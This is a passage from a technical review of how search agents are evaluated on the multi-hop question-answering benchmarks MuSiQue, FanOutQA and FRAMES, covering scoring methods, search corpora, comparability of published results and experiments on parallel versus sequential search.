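The shape of the graph and the scoring method together determine how much a single error costs. Suppose that every lookup succeeds with probability p = 0.9, that failures are independent, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. By the same pᵏ calculation as before, a four-hop chain then succeeds 65.6% of the time. A question with one list and n items needs n + 1 successful lookups for a complete answer. With five items, the probability is

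pⁿ⁺¹ = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531.

Partial credit changes the result. To get a particular item right, the agent needs only the list and that item's own lookup. The other items don't matter. The average share of correct items is therefore

p × p = 0.9² = 0.81,

regardless of how many items there are. With partial credit, a fan-out question is as hard as a two-hop chain, even if it has twenty items.

| Question | Lookups | All-or-nothing score | Average with partial credit |
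|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hop chain | 4 | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| *How I Met Your Mother* | 6 | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| One list and five items | 6 | 53.1% | 81.0% |

The chain question and the list question each need six lookups and are equally likely to be answered completely, but the list question's average score is 28 points higher when partial answers count. A chain has only one final answer, so an agent that gets five of six hops right receives no credit. On the list question, the agent gets all five items right 53% of the time and exactly four right 30% of the time. It finds the list but gets three or fewer items right 7% of the time, and it fails to find the list 10% of the time.

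FanOutQA's own scores show a similar gap between complete and partial answers. The volunteers who answered its questions had a loose accuracy of 68.5% but a strict accuracy of 28.9%. On a question with seven hops, a success rate of 83% per lookup would give similar scores, 69% loose and 27% strict. The volunteers probably found the facts more often than that, because some of their errors were differences in wording.

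The assumption of 90% is realistic for recent agents. For seven hops, it predicts a loose accuracy of 81% and a strict accuracy of 48%. The agents that Guo and colleagues tested came very close to the predicted loose accuracy and scored 4 to 9 points below the predicted strict accuracy.

In practice, failures are not independent. An agent that stops too early misses several items at once, and an agent that finds one song's length in an article's summary box will probably find the others in the same place. For the same average share of correct items, clustered failures produce more complete answers and more very poor ones than independent failures would. Comparing loose accuracy with strict accuracy can therefore show whether an agent misses one item on most questions or nearly everything on a few, which loose accuracy alone can't show.

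### The mistakes that lower each score most

In MuSiQue, the most damaging mistake is to carry a wrong name forward. Suppose a question asks when Ronnie Morris's team last beat the winner of the 1894–95 FA Cup. An agent might pick Notts County, who won the final in 1894, instead of Aston Villa, who won in 1895. It can then search for the last time Morris's team, Birmingham City, beat Notts County, and find a real date that is the wrong answer. Nothing in that result shows that the team is wrong. An agent has more chances to make this mistake in a longer chain. *MEGRAG* (2026), which introduces a system that can retrieve evidence in several steps, reports an F1 of 65.4 on two-hop MuSiQue questions and 37.9 on four-hop questions.

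F1 falls slightly more than accumulated errors alone would predict. If F1 were the probability of success, a score of 65.4 on two-hop questions would imply about 81% success per hop, and four hops at that rate would give a score of 43. The system may also have stopped too soon. It averaged only 2.5 retrieval steps on the four-hop questions, whose graphs have a depth of three or four. Some steps may have covered more than one hop, so the low average doesn't prove that the system skipped any hops.

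In FanOutQA, an agent mostly loses marks by leaving items out. A wrong list can ruin the whole answer, but missing one item lowers the loose score only by that item's share. String matching sometimes fails to detect an omission. One question asks for the five most popular grape varieties from Bordeaux and the area where each is most planted. The reference answer is "Saint-Emilion" for both Cabernet Franc and Sémillon, so an agent that looked up only Cabernet Franc would write "Saint-Emilion" once and match the string for both grapes.

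FRAMES gives no credit unless the final answer is correct, so its scores combine both kinds of mistake with errors in calculation. An agent that has to add up five values from a list needs six successful lookups, one for the list and one for each value, and a correct sum. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the agent answers correctly only 48% of the time. But most FRAMES questions need just two or three articles. With three lookups and one calculation, the chance is 66%, the same as for a four-hop chain in MuSiQue.

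Calculation is probably a smaller risk for current models, since those that Tao and colleagues tested rarely failed once they had the right articles. A wrong answer on FRAMES is now more likely to come from the search, or from choosing the wrong fact on the right page, than from the arithmetic.

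## The three benchmarks run with search tools: set-ups and scores

A benchmark supplies questions and reference answers, but researchers testing a search agent on it must also decide what text the agent can search, how many queries it may send and how to grade its answers. Xiong and Zhang (2026) point out in *SimpleWikiSearch* that papers often compare scores as if only the language model mattered, and that many do not state these other choices.

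The FanOutQA and FRAMES papers had already tested models that searched a saved copy of Wikipedia, so these benchmarks needed little adapting. MuSiQue needed more, because it gave the model 20 paragraphs and nothing to search. Studies of search agents usually keep its questions and answers but replace the paragraphs with a larger collection of text. The collection varies between studies and affects how hard the questions are.

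### Where agents search for MuSiQue's answers

Some researchers still supply the paragraphs. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) gives the model 18 documents with each MuSiQue question and tells it not to use outside sources. This tests how well the model reads, since it doesn't have to find the documents.

A common next step is to pool the paragraphs of many questions into one searchable collection. *Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) pools all the paragraphs supplied with the development questions. For MuSiQue-Ans, that is at most 48,340 paragraphs (2,417 questions × 20 paragraphs each), and fewer once duplicates are removed. In *State-Centric Decision Process*, Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) give the size of their pool as about 84,000 paragraphs in an appendix but 5 million in the caption of the results table.

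When an agent searches a pool, the order of the hops matters. The search is easier than on the open web because the pool is small and certain to contain every fact the question needs. But the pool also contains MuSiQue's distractors, so a vague query will probably return many paragraphs that seem relevant but don't contain the needed fact.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, pooled whole articles instead. They looked up the titles of MuSiQue's paragraphs in a recent copy of Wikipedia, which gave them 16,583 articles and let them keep 2,409 of the 2,417 development questions. They did not check the articles' content, so an article may no longer contain the sentence that a question relies on.

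Many other studies use a copy of English Wikipedia from 20 December 2018, which an earlier project split into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. It is about 250 times as large as a pool of 84,000 paragraphs, so the agent's queries have to be more precise. Xiong and Zhang note that the collection's makers removed tables, lists and the summary boxes of articles. That should do little harm to MuSiQue, whose evidence is ordinary paragraphs, but would do much more to FRAMES, which has many questions about tables and summary boxes.

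The 2018 copy may also lack some of the facts in MuSiQue's own paragraphs, which no search of that copy could then find. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) added those paragraphs to the collection so that their agents could reach the necessary facts. In *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe their collection only as the full 2018 Wikipedia.

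The live web has the most text. One page may cover several hops, and the same fact usually appears on many pages. But pages can contradict each other, and they change over time, so nobody can repeat an experiment exactly. Another model may also handle the searching. In the web version of the experiment in *Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models*, GPT-4.1 mini receives each query, searches the web and passes back what it finds.

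### Why MuSiQue scores from different papers are hard to compare

The table shows the best MuSiQue score in each of five papers from 2026.

| Paper | Model | Searchable text | Questions | Limit | Scorer | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues | GPT-4o | 84,000 or 5 million paragraphs | 1,000 | Failed attempts per step | Exact match | 41.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Tongyi DeepResearch | 16,583 articles | 2,409 | 100 steps | Exact match | 29.2 |
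| Fan and colleagues | Two agents based on Qwen3-8B | 2018 Wikipedia and supplied paragraphs | 1,252 | 3 searches | Answer contains the reference | 49.3 |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.4 nano | 2018 Wikipedia | 500 | 300 turns | Model judge | 46.2 |
| Xiong and Zhang | GPT-5.4 | June 2026 Wikipedia | 300 | 20 rounds | Model judge | 58.3 |

Read as a ranking, the table would put a pair of small agents with three searches between them ahead of an agent with 300 turns. Much of the explanation is probably the choice of questions. MuSiQue's development set has exactly 1,252 two-hop questions, the same number as in Fan and colleagues' main test, and they report longer questions separately. Their system scored 37.9% on three-hop questions and 20.2% on four-hop questions. If one weights the three scores by the make-up of the development set, the overall result is

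(1,252 × 49.3 + 760 × 37.9 + 405 × 20.2) / 2,417 ≈ 40.8%.

The scoring method can affect results even more. When GPT-5.4 answered Xiong and Zhang's 300 questions, its F1 was 39.9, but the judge accepted 58.3% of the same answers. *MARCH* (2025) reports an exact match of 20.6 and an F1 of 59.4 for its system CLARION on MuSiQue, averaged over three language models. This wide gap suggests that many answers contained the right words plus extra ones.

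Wang and colleagues' search system, Sieve, had an exact-match score of 29.2 in their own test, while the judge in Kim and colleagues' test accepted 40.2% of its answers. The scoring method is only one possible reason for the difference, because the language model, the searchable text and the sample of questions also changed.

Small samples add uncertainty. If a model answers a share p of n randomly chosen questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is about

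1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a score of 45%, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 5.6 points with 300 questions, 4.4 with 500 and 2.0 with all 2,417. Comparisons are somewhat more precise when both systems answer the same questions, but a lead of two or three points on a sample of 500 is still weak evidence that one system is better.

The limits on searching also vary widely. Fan and colleagues' agents could run at most three searches and read at most nine passages of 200 words each, or 1,800 words in total. Three searches are enough for a two-hop question even if one query fails, but not for a four-hop question in which each hop needs its own search.

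Researchers don't always run the systems they compare against. *SEARCH-R* (2026) copies the MuSiQue scores of several rival systems from an earlier paper. Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues used each rival's published result, obtained with its original language model. Their agent, which runs on GPT-4o, scored 41.4 on exact match, against 34.2 for IRCoT, a 2023 method from the MuSiQue team that alternates between reasoning and retrieval. IRCoT ran on the much older GPT-3, which may account for some of the seven-point gap.

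Searching the same text isn't enough to make scores comparable. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* also uses the 2018 copy of Wikipedia and reports MuSiQue scores between 5.4% and 16.2% for two earlier search agents, Search-o1 and Search-R1, whereas the lowest score in Kim and colleagues' experiment was 37.8%.

### SimpleWikiSearch: the same set-up for several datasets

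Xiong and Zhang used the same set-up to test models on several datasets. Their agents searched a copy of English Wikipedia from 1 June 2026, with about 7.2 million articles. Xiong and Zhang kept the tables and split the copy into sections of roughly 1,536 tokens, much longer than the 100-word passages of the 2018 collection. Each agent had three tools, for searching, opening a page and submitting an answer, and could make up to five tool calls at once in each of 20 rounds.

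The next table gives per-question averages for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters. The last column uses a random sample of 300 questions per dataset, and the other columns use all the questions.

| Dataset | Searches | Rounds | Tokens | Answers submitted | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 3.4 | 4.2 | 24,728 | 96.8% | 89.7% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 | 6.8 | 56,234 | 87.8% | 73.0% |
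| MuSiQue | 8.8 | 10.9 | 104,643 | 73.3% | 43.7% |
| FRAMES | 8.9 | 11.3 | 119,330 | 71.0% | 57.7% |

The 4-billion-parameter version of the model searched slightly more and submitted fewer answers, 68.5% on MuSiQue and 66.3% on FRAMES.

The number of hops doesn't explain these differences. MuSiQue's development questions have 2.6 hops on average, so the model made more than three searches per hop. HotpotQA questions mostly have two hops, but the model made about one and a half times as many searches for them as for 2WikiMultihopQA questions. This is possibly because a program generated the 2WikiMultihopQA questions from database entries, so they tend to use the exact names that appear in Wikipedia.

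On MuSiQue and FRAMES, more than a quarter of the runs ended without an answer, and Xiong and Zhang attribute many of these to the limit of 20 rounds. The average round counts include these unfinished runs. If every unfinished MuSiQue run used all 20 rounds, the finished ones averaged about 7.5.

The limit on rounds also lowers the scores. On the full MuSiQue development set, the judge accepted the model's answers to 40.5% of the questions, counting missing answers as wrong, and to about 55% of the questions the model answered. A higher limit would probably raise the overall score, but not to 55%, because the questions where the model ran out of rounds are likely to be harder.

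The agents rarely searched in parallel. On MuSiQue, they averaged 10.6 actions (searches, page openings and submissions) in 10.9 rounds, or about one per round, although the tools allowed five.

### One search or many on MuSiQue

Wang and colleagues tested how much repeated search helps, using one language model and one collection. The model, Tongyi DeepResearch, has 30 billion parameters and was trained for web research. In the one-shot runs, a program searched once with the question as the query and gave the results to the model, which then had to answer. In the iterative runs, the model wrote its own queries and could take up to 100 steps.

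Here, "recall" is the share of questions for which the search results included at least one of the annotated articles. The token counts leave out repeated copies of the conversation history.

| Method | Exact match (%) | Recall (%) | Tokens | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One keyword search | 7.8 | 66.0 | 2,000 | 1 |
| One search by meaning, using embeddings | 11.0 | 82.6 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Repeated keyword search, every result in full | 20.9 | 86.7 | 108,000 | 78.3 |
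| Repeated keyword search, agent opens chosen articles | 26.1 | 95.2 | 43,000 | 28.7 |
| Sieve, agent opens chosen sections | 29.2 | 95.4 | 21,000 | 32.6 |

All the iterative methods except Sieve scored between 20.5 and 26.9 on exact match, two to three times the one-shot scores. Repeated search helped much less on HotpotQA, raising exact match from about 30 to between 40 and 44. That fits the differences between the datasets, since many HotpotQA questions name everything the agent needs to look up or let it skip a hop.

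The one-shot runs had a recall of 66% and 83%, yet the model answered only about one question in ten correctly. Much of this gap arises because recall counts a search as a success if it finds any one of the right articles. A search with the Billy Giles question will probably find the article on Giles, and this counts even if no article about Northern Ireland's currency appears. Every MuSiQue question needs at least two paragraphs, so the model may still be unable to answer. Evidence coverage would have shown that some of the needed articles were missing.

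Repeated search also gave the model far more text, and Wang and colleagues did not compare it with a single search that returned a similar amount. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because the agent that received every result in full read the most and scored lower than the agent that chose which articles to open.

Sieve's lead over the other iterative methods is less certain than those methods' lead over one-shot search. Sieve lets the agent require certain words in an article's title or text and then open a single section. It also comes with a long manual on writing queries, which the standard search agents did not have. With another model, OpenResearcher, Sieve's advantage on MuSiQue shrank to 0.6 points.

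Wang and colleagues also sorted the errors. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, between 48% and 60% of all questions ended in a "synthesis failure", in which the agent opened at least one annotated article but still answered incorrectly. They conclude that agents need to get better at extracting and combining evidence. However, the category also includes an agent that reads about Giles but never finds the page on currency, and one that answers "British pound" when exact match requires "pound sterling".

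Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues traced about 76% of their own agent's MuSiQue failures to searches that did not return the necessary evidence, which is nearly the opposite of Wang and colleagues' conclusion. Their agent checks each intermediate finding against the retrieved text before moving on, and its failed runs still completed 60% to 64% of the hops. A run that completes the first hop or two and then gets stuck would often count as a synthesis failure under Wang and colleagues' definition, so the two results may describe the same problem.

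### Open Deep Search on FRAMES

In *Open Deep Search*, Alzubi, Brooks and colleagues (2025) built two versions of a web-search agent and tested both on FRAMES with the same language model, DeepSeek-R1. Each version decided how many searches to make. Version 1 averaged 1.00 searches per question, though it could have made more, and answered 56.7% of questions correctly. Version 2 averaged 3.39 searches and answered 75.3% correctly.

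It would be wrong to credit all of the 18.6 points to the extra searches, because the versions differ in other ways:

- **Actions:** Version 1 writes out its reasoning and then chooses to search, calculate or keep thinking. Version 2 writes Python code that calls the search tool, so it can combine searches with other operations.
- **Arithmetic:** Version 1 sends calculations to the online calculator Wolfram Alpha, while version 2 can do them in its own code.
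- **Examples:** Version 1 sees worked examples that resemble the question, drawn from a set of 200 that participants in a community campaign wrote.
- **Failed attempts:** If version 1 finds no answer, the model answers several times without further searching, and the system picks from the largest group of similar answers.

Since many FRAMES questions involve arithmetic, better handling of numbers could account for part of the gain.

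Another experiment by Alzubi and colleagues shows how much the instructions matter. The older model Llama 3.1 70B answered 34.3% of FRAMES questions without searching. Adding results from their search tool lowered its score to 27.6%, although it raised the model's score on SimpleQA, a set of questions about single facts, from 21.2% to 82.4%. Telling the model to reason in steps and choose its own actions brought the FRAMES score to 37.4%, and adding the worked examples brought it to 49.5%. This final version scored almost 22 points higher than the version given only search results, with hardly any more searching (an average of 1.05 searches per question).

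A second search helped on some questions. For one, Llama had to find the birth year of the leader of the band whose song Kanye West sampled in "Power". The first results identified the song, "21st Century Schizoid Man", and the band, King Crimson, but not the band's leader. Llama supplied the leader's name from memory, then searched for "Robert Fripp birth year" to complete the last hop and found the answer, 1946.

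### Scores in 2026

Xiong and Zhang tested four models on samples of 300 questions with the same tools, searchable text and judge, so the models' scores can be compared directly.

| Model | MuSiQue, judged correct (%) | FRAMES, judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 33.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.7 | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.7 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | 84.3 |

FRAMES still distinguishes small models from large ones, but it did not separate the two strongest models in this comparison. DeepSeek-V4-Pro led GPT-5.4 by four questions out of 300, which is well within the margin of error. Both scored far above the 66% that Gemini 1.5 Pro reached in 2024 after five rounds of search. Scores could still rise somewhat, since current models answered nearly all of a selected group of FRAMES questions when Tao and colleagues gave them the source articles.

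On MuSiQue, GPT-5.4 answered 41 more questions correctly than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only one point higher than Qwen3.5-9B on MuSiQue, compared with 28 points higher on FRAMES. A low MuSiQue score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model searches in general.

Kim and colleagues' results from October 2026 support the same conclusion. They gave GPT-5.4 nano eight different search interfaces, from plain keyword search to their own system, IndexAct, which lets the agent narrow down a set of documents before reading any of them. Across the interfaces, accuracy ranged from 30.5% to 73.5% on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, but only from 37.8% to 46.2% on MuSiQue. A better search interface helps less when questions have at most four hops, and it can't help when the reference answer is wrong or is one of several valid answers.

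The three 2026 comparisons by Xiong and Zhang, Wang and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues do not include FanOutQA. Guo and colleagues tested agents on it that year, but with a small collection of documents instead of all of Wikipedia.

### Questions with several right answers

MuSiQue includes a question about when Napoleon occupied the city where the mother of the woman who brought Louis XVI style to court died. The woman is Marie Antoinette, and her mother, Maria Theresa, died in Vienna. Napoleon occupied Vienna twice, in 1805 and 1809. If the supplied paragraph mentions only one occupation, a reader has no reason to consider the other. An agent that searches all of Wikipedia can find both, and a scorer that accepts only one year will mark the other wrong.

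A model judge doesn't solve this problem. It can accept different wording, but it has no basis for accepting 1809 when the reference is 1805. Xiong and Zhang instruct their judge to reject any answer that contradicts the reference. About 28% of MuSiQue's development questions list at least one alternative answer. These alternatives help with different spellings and names, but they would include the year of a second occupation of Vienna only if the dataset's creators knew about it.

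*A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) introduces an automatic way to find such questions, because paying people to check large multi-hop datasets is expensive. The program has a model attempt a question several times, collects the different answers, and checks whether evidence supports each one. In the Napoleon example, one attempt might end in 1805 and another in 1809, and the program should keep both if it finds evidence for each.

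They then trained a search model by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a score for each answer it produces. Their score, AnsF1, can give credit for more than one correct answer. Suppose such a score compares whole answers the way ordinary F1 compares words. If 1805 and 1809 are both valid, a model that gives only 1805 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. If 1809 were the only reference answer, the same model would score 0, and training would discourage a correct answer.

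The method can find only alternatives that the model reaches in at least one attempt, and the evidence check can make mistakes. The method also changes how the model learns without correcting the reference answers that other researchers use. Until someone corrects those answers, an agent may lose marks for reporting both occupations.

### Answers that go out of date

A similar problem arises when answers change over time. The MuSiQue question about Ronnie Morris's team asks when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa, so its answer changes each time Birmingham wins that fixture. The answer to a question about a place's currency can change too. If Billy Giles had died in Zagreb, the right answer would have been the Croatian kuna in 2018 and the euro from January 2023.

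On MuSiQue, as on FanOutQA and FRAMES, an agent that searches the live web may lose marks for an answer that is currently correct but differs from an older reference answer. A saved copy of Wikipedia avoids this only if it is about as old as the reference answers. Xiong and Zhang's copy, for example, is several years newer than MuSiQue's answers. The 2018 copy is closer in age to much of MuSiQue, but it lacks the information needed to answer the many FRAMES questions about later events.

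Annotators added dates to the text of some FRAMES questions, so those dates remain in any set-up. FanOutQA's date is in the prompt, so a researcher who copies only the questions loses it. MuSiQue's short questions usually give no date, so an agent has no basis for ignoring a more recent match.

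## Experiments on searching one query at a time or several at once

Xiong and Zhang's agents could make five tool calls in each round but usually made one. Other researchers have trained agents to send several queries at once when the hops don't depend on each other, and have compared them with agents that send one at a time. How well the parallel agents do depends on whether the measure is search rounds, cost, evidence coverage or correct answers.

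### Training questions with both kinds of hop

Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an agent, HybridDeepSearcher, to decide at each step whether to send one query or several. They first released their paper, *Hybrid Deep Searcher*, in August 2025, and the ICLR 2026 version has results on MuSiQue, FanOutQA and FRAMES.

The training questions had to contain parallel and sequential hops. Ko and colleagues made them with the language model Qwen3-32B in four steps:

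1. Take a question about a single fact, pick out its main entity, and collect related questions from Google's "People Also Ask" box. Drop related questions that lead to the same documents.
2. Summarise what the documents for each related question reveal about the entity.
3. Write a question that describes the entity through these facts without naming it.
4. Put this description in place of the entity in the original question, and check that a single retrieval can't answer the result.

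For example, these steps could turn "What is the population of Belfast?" into "What is the population of the city that built the *Titanic* and was the birthplace of C. S. Lewis?" An agent can look up the ship and the writer in the same round, but it must identify Belfast before looking up the population.

The parallel hops in such a question follow two clues to the same city, and either clue may be enough to identify it. In FanOutQA, by contrast, each parallel hop usually supplies a separate part of the answer, so the agent can't skip any.

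A model then attempted each question four times, and Ko and colleagues kept the 2,111 of 7,948 attempts that ended in the correct answer. They allowed mistakes that the model later corrected, so that the agent could learn to recover from errors. The model solved only 38.9% of the questions at least once, so the training data contain no examples for the hardest ones. Checking only the final answer also lets through attempts that relied on lucky guesses or included unnecessary searches.

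### Scores on MuSiQue, FanOutQA and FRAMES

Ko and colleagues compared their agent with four earlier ones. Search-o1 relies on instructions alone and sends one query at a time. Search-R1 also sends one at a time, but it learned to search through reinforcement learning. DeepResearcher learned in a similar way. RAG-R1 can send several queries at once. Each cell gives the F1 score and then the share of answers that a model judge accepted, both in percent.

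| Method | MuSiQue | FanOutQA | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 12.8 / 16.4 | 10.9 / 3.2 | 14.0 / 17.5 |
| Standard retrieval | 15.8 / 24.8 | 20.6 / 5.6 | 21.9 / 30.9 |
| Search-o1 | 23.4 / 31.8 | 26.7 / 8.7 | 34.2 / 48.6 |
| Search-R1 | 26.6 / 29.1 | 10.1 / 1.2 | 27.3 / 34.8 |
| DeepResearcher | 21.7 / 23.4 | 26.4 / 6.5 | 28.5 / 36.6 |
| RAG-R1 | 29.7 / 32.4 | 28.2 / 10.0 | 35.8 / 45.6 |
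| HybridDeepSearcher | 31.2 / 35.1 | 44.1 / 20.0 | 39.1 / 54.0 |

HybridDeepSearcher scored highest on all three benchmarks. Its F1 lead over RAG-R1 was 1.5 points on MuSiQue, 3.3 on FRAMES and 15.9 on FanOutQA. One would expect the leads to fall in this order if parallel search helps most on wide questions.

RAG-R1 also sends several queries at once, so parallel search alone can't explain HybridDeepSearcher's lead over it. The agents were also trained on different data. A summary of *Hybrid Deep Searcher* describes the agent as a version of Qwen3-8B trained on successful searches by the larger Qwen3-32B, so some of its lead may come from imitating a stronger model. To isolate the effect of parallel search, one could train a second agent on the same searches, with each group of parallel queries rewritten as a series of single ones.

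One FRAMES question, which requires the running times of John Carpenter's films, shows how parallel search can help. HybridDeepSearcher looked up 12 films at once and correctly chose *Starman*, which runs 115 minutes. DeepResearcher guessed *The Thing*, and Search-o1 got stuck repeating queries.

### Why Search-R1 does worse than standard retrieval on FanOutQA

On MuSiQue, Search-R1's F1 is 26.6, compared with 15.8 for standard retrieval. On FanOutQA, standard retrieval does better, scoring 20.6 to Search-R1's 10.1. These results don't show that searching one query at a time suits chained questions like MuSiQue's but not list questions like FanOutQA's, because Search-o1 also searches this way and beat standard retrieval on FanOutQA by about six points.

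Search-R1's training probably explains much of the reversal. As Zhao and colleagues describe, it was trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct. Answers in these datasets are mostly a single name, date or short phrase, so training rarely rewarded the model for writing a list. For example, a reference answer might give four universities and a number for each, eight words in all. An agent that answers only "Brown 11" would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, for an F1 of 0.4. A judge would reject the answer as incomplete, even if the agent had found all four numbers.

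Search-R1's short answers also seem to inflate its F1 on MuSiQue. It leads standard retrieval by 10.8 points on F1 but by only 4.3 on the judge's score, which doesn't penalise extra words the way F1 does. The judge accepted more answers from Search-o1 than from Search-R1, although Search-o1 had the lower F1.

On FanOutQA, Search-R1 did slightly worse than a model with no search. Standard retrieval nearly doubled that model's F1 in the same experiment, so poor search results, which can confuse a model, are unlikely to explain Search-R1's score on their own.

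Search-R1 may also have stopped searching too soon. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on other datasets, it averaged two to four model calls per question, including the one that wrote the answer. With one query per call, that is too few for the seven or so lookups in an average FanOutQA question. Ko and colleagues' coverage results leave out Search-R1, so they don't show how much of the evidence it found. To separate the two causes, one could give the pages Search-R1 retrieved to another model and ask it for the complete list.

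### When an agent finds more evidence but answers fewer questions

For the other agents, Ko and colleagues measured evidence coverage, given here in percent.

| Benchmark | HybridDeepSearcher | DeepResearcher | RAG-R1 | Search-o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 40.7 | 38.8 | 35.9 | 33.4 |
| FanOutQA | 61.0 | 49.9 | 53.2 | 38.3 |
| FRAMES | 55.8 | 49.0 | 48.0 | 44.8 |

HybridDeepSearcher found the most evidence and gave the most correct answers, but among the other agents, finding more evidence did not always lead to more correct answers. On MuSiQue, DeepResearcher found more of the evidence than Search-o1 or RAG-R1, yet the judge accepted only 23.4% of its answers, compared with 31.8% for Search-o1 and 32.4% for RAG-R1. On FRAMES, DeepResearcher's coverage was about four points higher than Search-o1's, but its accuracy was 12 points lower.

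This can happen because coverage is an average over documents, while a chain needs all of its facts. For example, an agent that finds exactly one of the two documents for every two-hop question would have 50% coverage but never complete a chain. An agent that finds both documents for 40% of the questions and neither for the rest would have only 40% coverage, but it could answer 40% of the questions from what it found.

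An agent can also misread a document it retrieves, or find the fact on a page that the annotators didn't list. Some agents may remember more than others. Coverage therefore measures how widely an agent searched, but not whether its answer came from what it found.

HybridDeepSearcher's lead on MuSiQue grew with the number of documents needed, from two points on two-document questions to nine on four-document questions. Parallel search may explain part of this growth, since four-document questions often branch and two-document questions never do. But the agent may also have been better at finishing long chains. Separate scores for chains and branching questions would help distinguish these explanations.

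### ParallelSearch: rewarding an agent for splitting questions

Zhao and colleagues compared agents with the same starting models and training data. They used Search-R1 as their baseline and trained their own agent, ParallelSearch, with a different reward. To test both, they sorted questions from three datasets by the type that each dataset already recorded:

- **HotpotQA:** comparison questions count as parallel and bridge questions as sequential.
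- **2WikiMultihopQA:** comparison questions count as parallel. Inference questions, which apply a logical rule to several facts, and compositional questions, which form a chain, count as sequential. Questions that combine a chain with a comparison are in neither group.
- **MultiHop-RAG**, a set of questions about news articles: comparison questions count as parallel and inference questions as sequential.

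Most of the reward comes from the answer, which earns 1 if it matches the reference exactly. There is a small adjustment for the format, and a bonus for splitting parallel questions and leaving sequential ones whole. The last part depends on s, the number of search turns:

parallel or single-hop question: −0.35 × |s − 1|

sequential question: −0.35 × (2 − min(s, 2)).

On the question about Monet and Pissarro, an agent loses no reward if it sends both queries in one turn, and loses 0.35 if it uses two turns. On a chain question, it loses 0.35 if it stops after one search and nothing if it makes two or more. The reward therefore encourages the agent to continue after the first hop, but gives no extra credit for a third or fourth search.

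The next table gives results for two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The base version has had only its initial training, and the instruct version has also been trained to follow instructions. In each cell, the first number is for Search-R1 and the second is for ParallelSearch.

| Questions | Number | Instruct: exact match (%) | Instruct: model calls | Base: exact match (%) | Base: model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
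| HotpotQA, parallel | 1,487 | 58.0 → 65.6 | 2.37 → 2.08 | 64.1 → 67.3 | 4.00 → 2.13 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, parallel | 3,040 | 47.6 → 65.0 | 3.05 → 2.03 | 62.4 → 69.1 | 4.00 → 2.34 |
| MultiHop-RAG, parallel | 856 | 50.9 → 64.1 | 2.73 → 2.57 | 56.9 → 57.3 | 4.00 → 2.89 |
| HotpotQA, sequential | 5,918 | 31.1 → 37.4 | 2.34 → 3.55 | 37.9 → 40.6 | 3.99 → 3.65 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, sequential | 6,785 | 21.2 → 22.5 | 2.70 → 3.58 | 25.8 → 26.1 | 3.99 → 4.05 |
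| MultiHop-RAG, sequential | 816 | 77.3 → 86.2 | 2.26 → 3.33 | 87.8 → 91.2 | 3.97 → 3.55 |

Zhao and colleagues report a gain of 12.7% on parallel questions with 30.4% fewer model calls. The gain is the average for the instruct version alone, in percentage points of accuracy, while the reduction in calls is an average over the instruct and base versions. The instruct version made about 18% fewer calls, and the base version gained 3.4 points with about 39% fewer.

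Many comparison questions are also easy to guess. An agent that picks between Monet and Pissarro at random is right half the time, so an agent may score 58% on such questions with fairly little successful search.

On sequential questions, none of which needs splitting, the instruct version gained 5.5 points on average and made about 43% more model calls. The penalty for stopping after one search may explain the higher score better than parallel search does. On MuSiQue as a whole, exact match rose from 15.1% to 19.7% for the instruct version and from 18.7% to 22.9% for the base version.

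Telling Search-R1 to split questions was not a reliable substitute for training. With that instruction, the base version split only 9% to 20% of the parallel questions and made about five model calls per question instead of four. The instruct version split most of them, and its exact-match score rose on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA but fell on MultiHop-RAG.

### CHART: the same number of searches in fewer rounds

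An agent that sends more queries sees more text, which could raise its score even if sending them together had no benefit. In *CHART*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed most of this difference by limiting two agents to 25 searches each. They trained both agents from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the same data and a reward with no term for parallel search. One agent could send one query in each of 25 rounds, and the other could send up to five in each of five rounds. The table gives averages for 150 questions that each agent answered once.

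| | One query per round | Up to five per round |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 47.3% | 51.3% |
| Search rounds | 10.9 | 2.5 |
| Model calls | 11.9 | 3.4 |
| Searches | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| Tokens read | 67,000 | 26,500 |
| Tokens written | 2,100 | 2,200 |

The parallel agent made almost as many searches but needed less than a quarter of the rounds. It also read far fewer tokens, because the model rereads the whole conversation at every call. Suppose that an agent makes ten searches and each returns r tokens. If it searches one query at a time, it reads r tokens after the first search, 2r after the second and so on, for a total of

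r + 2r + … + 10r = 55r.

If it sends two groups of five, it reads 5r and then 10r, or 15r in total.

The difference in accuracy is much less certain. Four percentage points on 150 questions is six questions, which is well within the margin of error. Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained each agent once, so chance differences in training could also have affected the result. They found the gain mainly on questions of medium difficulty, but did not sort the questions into sequential and parallel ones.

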